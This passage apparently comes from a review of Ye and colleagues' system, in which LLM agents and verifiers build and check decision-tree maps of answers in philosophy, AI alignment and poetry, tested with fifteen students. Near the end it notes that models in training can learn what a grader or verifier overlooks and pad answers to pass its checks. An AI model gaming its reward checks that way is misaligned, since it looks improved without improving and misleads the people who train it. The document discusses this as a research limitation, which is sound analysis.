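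Full maps are much larger than this example. Philosophy maps average 60 decisions and 140 answers, AI alignment maps 173 and 394, and poetry maps 464 and 632. Since every option leads to either another decision or an answer, these averages imply about 3.3 options per decision in philosophy and AI alignment, and 2.4 in poetry. At 100 words each, the 140 answers in an average philosophy map would take about an hour to read.

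### Generate, check and repair

Claude Sonnet 4.6 builds the tree as a computer program that records which earlier option each decision follows from. One agent (a model that works through a task by itself) writes the first level or two and hands the branches to other agents, which work in parallel. Verifier models then apply six checks.

| Check | What it requires | How a map about death could fail it |
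|---|---|---|
| Unambiguity | A step leads to only one result | "Evaluate whether death can be bad for the person who dies" could lead to notes about lost experiences or about unfinished projects |
| Completeness | A decision includes the alternatives that a careful thinker would consider at that point | The decision about harm leaves out Epicurus |
| Faithfulness | A step assumes no more than its option told the user | The user agrees to consider whether death is bad for the dead, and the step assumes that lost experience is what makes it bad |
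| Grounding | An option fits what earlier decisions have settled | The user has accepted that death harms nobody, and an option treats this as still open |
| Continuity | Each question follows naturally from the last | A question about the harm of death leads straight to one about funeral customs |
| Uniqueness | Each option matches its own step and no other | Two options in one decision are so alike that they could swap steps |

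To check that a step is unambiguous, the verifier tries to carry it out in several different ways, and the step fails if the results differ. To check that a decision is complete, the verifier looks for missing alternatives that earlier decisions haven't ruled out. A decision can be complete even if it leaves finer distinctions for later.

Another agent reads the reports and makes repairs, such as adding an option or rewording a step. Repairs can cause new failures. Suppose the agent fixes the ambiguous step in the table by specifying that lost experience is what matters. The step now has only one result, but it assumes more than the user agreed to, so it fails the faithfulness check until the agent also rewrites the option. Developers can repeat the cycle, but Ye and colleagues say that passing all six checks at once is hard and that maps routinely fail some.

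### Whose idea of good reasoning?

Whether a list of options is complete depends on the field, so Ye and colleagues worked with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. Over repeated sessions, each expert helped produce a set of principles and a worked example, which the agents consult when they build and check a map.

In the philosophy guidance, the first decision is about method, with four to six options drawn from traditions such as analytic, continental, non-Western, feminist and religious thought. A further decision belongs in the tree only if skipping it would leave the answer undetermined. In the poetry guidance, the first decision is a specific image, followed by what makes that image hard to look away from, and finally form.

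In alignment, the first decision is about who is asking. In the worked example, a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader might come from a student with a debate assignment, someone who wants real propaganda or someone curious about rhetoric. The student gets a one-sided argument, the person who wants propaganda gets a refusal, and the curious person gets an analysis of how such arguments work. Under the guidance, a very permissive user should be able to reach an unhedged answer and a very cautious one should be able to reach a refusal, because leaving out either answer would settle the dispute in advance.

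The same question can therefore produce quite different maps. For "Should we fear death?", the philosophy system starts with how to investigate the question, while the alignment system starts with whether the user wants a philosophical discussion or is anxious about dying. Neither starting point is wrong, but the user doesn't choose between them. The person who picks the calibration makes that conceptual decision, and it doesn't appear on the map.

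A verifier that applied the expert's standards correctly 90% of the time would still get about six verdicts wrong on a philosophy map with 60 decisions, counting only the verdicts on completeness. The standards also come from one expert per field, and Ye and colleagues accept that a different expert could calibrate the system differently.

### Moving around the map

Users see the questions and options, but not the underlying states and steps. The left side of the screen shows the decisions made so far, the current question and its options. The right side shows the whole tree and the answers that the selected option still allows. Tags summarize the answers and let users filter them. Users can also trace an answer back to the decisions that led to it.

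This makes the tree easier to handle than Loom's, which branches wherever the text could continue differently. Two answers that say the same thing in different words can share a branch here, and a user can skip a large part of the tree by rejecting one assumption.

### What fifteen people changed

Ye and colleagues tested the system with five students in each field, who first used a more familiar tool. The philosophy students chose a question, discussed it with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes, and then had 10 minutes to write a short essay. They then explored a map of the same question and had five minutes to revise their essays.

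All five made changes. The student who wrote about death had first argued that we should fear it because it permanently ends experience and the construction of the self. After using the map, this student started over, and the new essay opens by observing that people interpret the question differently. Some ask how we ought to live, while others discuss whether death gives life meaning. The student decided that the real question was whether it is rational to fear eternal nothingness, and again answered yes.

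Another student argued in the first essay that two things can be indistinguishable without being identical, and in the second that they can't, given fine enough tests. The change isn't obviously an improvement, because the new thesis faces a well-known objection from the philosopher Max Black. He imagined a universe containing only two exactly similar spheres, which seem to share every property even though there are two of them. Because the study compares the essays without grading them, it shows that the students' thinking changed but not whether it improved.

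The five alignment participants were computer science students. Each took a contentious request from the CoVal dataset, ranked four replies to it and described an ideal reply. They then marked paths through a map as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. All of them revised their ideal reply or their list of what mattered. One participant, whose request was for a blog post about curing cancer with distilled cow urine, found that a single early assumption had spoiled every answer below it. This participant asked to mark the whole branch as bad at once, and afterwards wanted the model to assume less and to refer people to a doctor. Another changed position twice while exploring and returned to the original refusal.

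Three of the five participants became more confident in their views, one of them only slightly. The participant with the cow urine request and one who considered whether homosexuality is a sin became less confident. The latter explained, "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident." Ye and colleagues interpret this as engagement with the complexity of the question. That is plausible, since someone who has just seen many ways to handle a sensitive request has reason to doubt the first one that came to mind. But people also lose confidence when a tool confuses them, and two interviews can't rule that out for other users.

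The five poets spent about 20 minutes gathering material on a theme with ChatGPT and 20 with a map. None felt they had learned anything about poetry from ChatGPT, while four said they had from the map. After seeing the same habits in dozens of poems, one could finally name what they disliked, which was the second person and the placement of line breaks. Another discovered prose poems and fragments. The fifth poet felt "cluttered" by so many lines and preferred ChatGPT's smaller supply, which left more room for their own ideas. Of those who learned from the map, one felt that ideas "were being shoved into my brain", and another complained that users can't steer the system once they have given it a theme.

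### Would more time with a chatbot have worked as well?

Participants always used the familiar tool before the map. The philosophy students therefore had their first draft, more than half an hour of extra thought and instructions to revise when they returned to their essays. Many people would change an essay under those conditions, whatever they had been reading. The alignment participants spent about 10 minutes on the ranking task and 35 on the map. Only the poets had equal time with both tools, but they also used the map second, after they had warmed up to the theme.

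Ye and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say the philosophy students either stopped chatting on their own or saw little value in continuing. This is some evidence that more chatting wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't address the effects of rereading a draft and getting a second try at it.

The content of the revisions is better evidence than their number. One student found an idea on the map, that a genuine choice requires deliberation, and worked it into every paragraph of the essay. The same student thought ChatGPT could have produced such material if asked for, say, a theological framing, but wouldn't have known to ask. So the map may help mainly by suggesting questions, in which case a short list of questions might provide much of the same benefit.

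The study can't separate the effect of the tree from the effects of other differences between the map and ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's models at their default settings, while the map came from Claude with detailed guidance from an expert. The answers also differed in tone. One student found ChatGPT's replies noncommittal and the map's opinionated, and considered the opinionated ones more natural to engage with, but anyone can get opinionated replies from a chatbot by asking for them.

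For poetry, Ye and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to having many complete, specific poems to compare, rather than to the decisions. Participants talked about this more than about the tree. If that explanation is right, the same poems in a plain grid might have taught them as much. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't remove any component to measure its effect, so nobody knows whether the checks or the calibration made any difference to users.

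A follow-up study could settle much of this without a large budget. Half the students would use the map first, another group would read the map's answers as a plain list, and everyone would get the same amount of time. Philosophers who didn't know which tool a student had used could then grade the essays.

### A map of options isn't a count of answers

Each answer takes up one place on the map, whether a model would give it 80% of the time or never. The number of answers on a branch shows how far the agents developed that branch, not how popular or well supported it is.

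Suppose a map's first decision has two options. One leads straight to "yes", and the other leads to a second decision with three answers, all of them versions of "no". A quarter of the answers on the map are "yes", but someone who picks options at random will reach "yes" half the time. The model that built the map might say "yes" in 95% of its replies when asked the question directly. Only this last figure describes the model's response distribution. The tags on the screen summarize the answers on the map, so a user could easily mistake the share of "yes" answers there for the share of "yes" replies the model would give. Someone could make the same mistake in multiverse analysis by reading four positive results out of eight as a 50% chance that the chatbot users are better writers.

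The philosophy maps aim to include only answers that someone could defend, much like the pluralistic replies that set out every reasonable view. The alignment maps also contain replies that almost everyone would reject, because participants need something to mark as unacceptable. Including an answer is therefore not a recommendation in either field, and in the alignment maps it does not imply that the answer is defensible.

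An idea's absence from the map is harder to interpret. A language model proposes the options and a language model checks for missing ones, so an idea that neither produces is left out without any sign that it is missing. Using a different model for the check may add little, because different models often agreed even on their second choices in the one-word tests. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that viewpoints rare in the training data, or outside the expert's tradition, may not appear as branches. One participant called the map's questions "a pretty good covering set", and another estimated that the answers included about 90% of what they would expect. But people can only check a map against ideas they already have, and this one is meant to show them others. A stronger test would collect several hundred human answers to the same question and count how many fit on the map.

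One display could show both kinds of information. A researcher could sample a hundred replies to "Should we fear death?", match each to the path it fits best and write the counts on the branches. Users would then see which assumptions the model usually makes for them and which defensible paths it seldom takes. A branch with none of the hundred replies could still account for up to 3% of the model's replies overall.

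### Rewarding the process when nobody can check the answer

Ye and colleagues think the checks could help train models as well as build maps. Models have improved quickly in mathematics partly because software can check their answers and reward the correct ones. Nobody can check a poem or an answer about death this way, so developers usually fall back on examples of good answers or on rubrics, and a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without getting better.

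Fields without agreed answers often have standards for how to work towards one. A philosopher who rejects Epicurus's conclusion that we shouldn't fear death can still recognize that his argument states its assumptions and addresses the obvious alternatives. Ye and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for reasoning that meets such standards, whatever answer it reaches. This wouldn't require anyone to decide whether Epicurus was right. It might also keep models' reasoning in a form that people can follow, which rewards for pleasing answers don't encourage. The researchers haven't trained a model this way.

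These checks are also proxies. A language model applies them, and a model in training could learn what that verifier overlooks, just as the medical models learned what their grader would accept. The checks should be harder to exploit than a single score because passing one can make another harder to pass. For example, a model that makes its steps more specific to avoid ambiguity risks failing on faithfulness. But a model could still learn to pad each decision with the alternatives the verifier tends to suggest.

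A more basic difficulty is that none of the six checks tests whether a commitment is true or whether one step gives a good reason for the next. In the worked example on free will, one path ends with the option that we typically do have the kind of freedom that is compatible with determinism. The accompanying step tells the model to argue that most of our choices meet that standard. This step easily passes the unambiguity check because it states the conclusion the model is supposed to reach. That is fine for a map meant to show users what they would be accepting. But if the checks were used as a training signal, they would reward a model for stating its assumptions clearly even when those assumptions were bad.

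Researchers in mathematics have rewarded models for individual steps, and they can check whether this works by counting correct final answers. Philosophy also lacks this check, so if a model's paths kept scoring better while its essays got worse, only human readers could notice, and they might disagree with each other.

The project's philosophy expert said that philosophers mostly argue about how such a tree is calibrated, meaning which questions are worth asking and which inferences are legitimate, rather than which path to take through it. Training a model on one expert's calibration would therefore give every user that expert's position on what philosophers most dispute. Ye and colleagues imagine marketplaces where experts could share rival calibrations. Users would then have to choose an expert before seeing any map, and they would need a way to learn how the experts differ.
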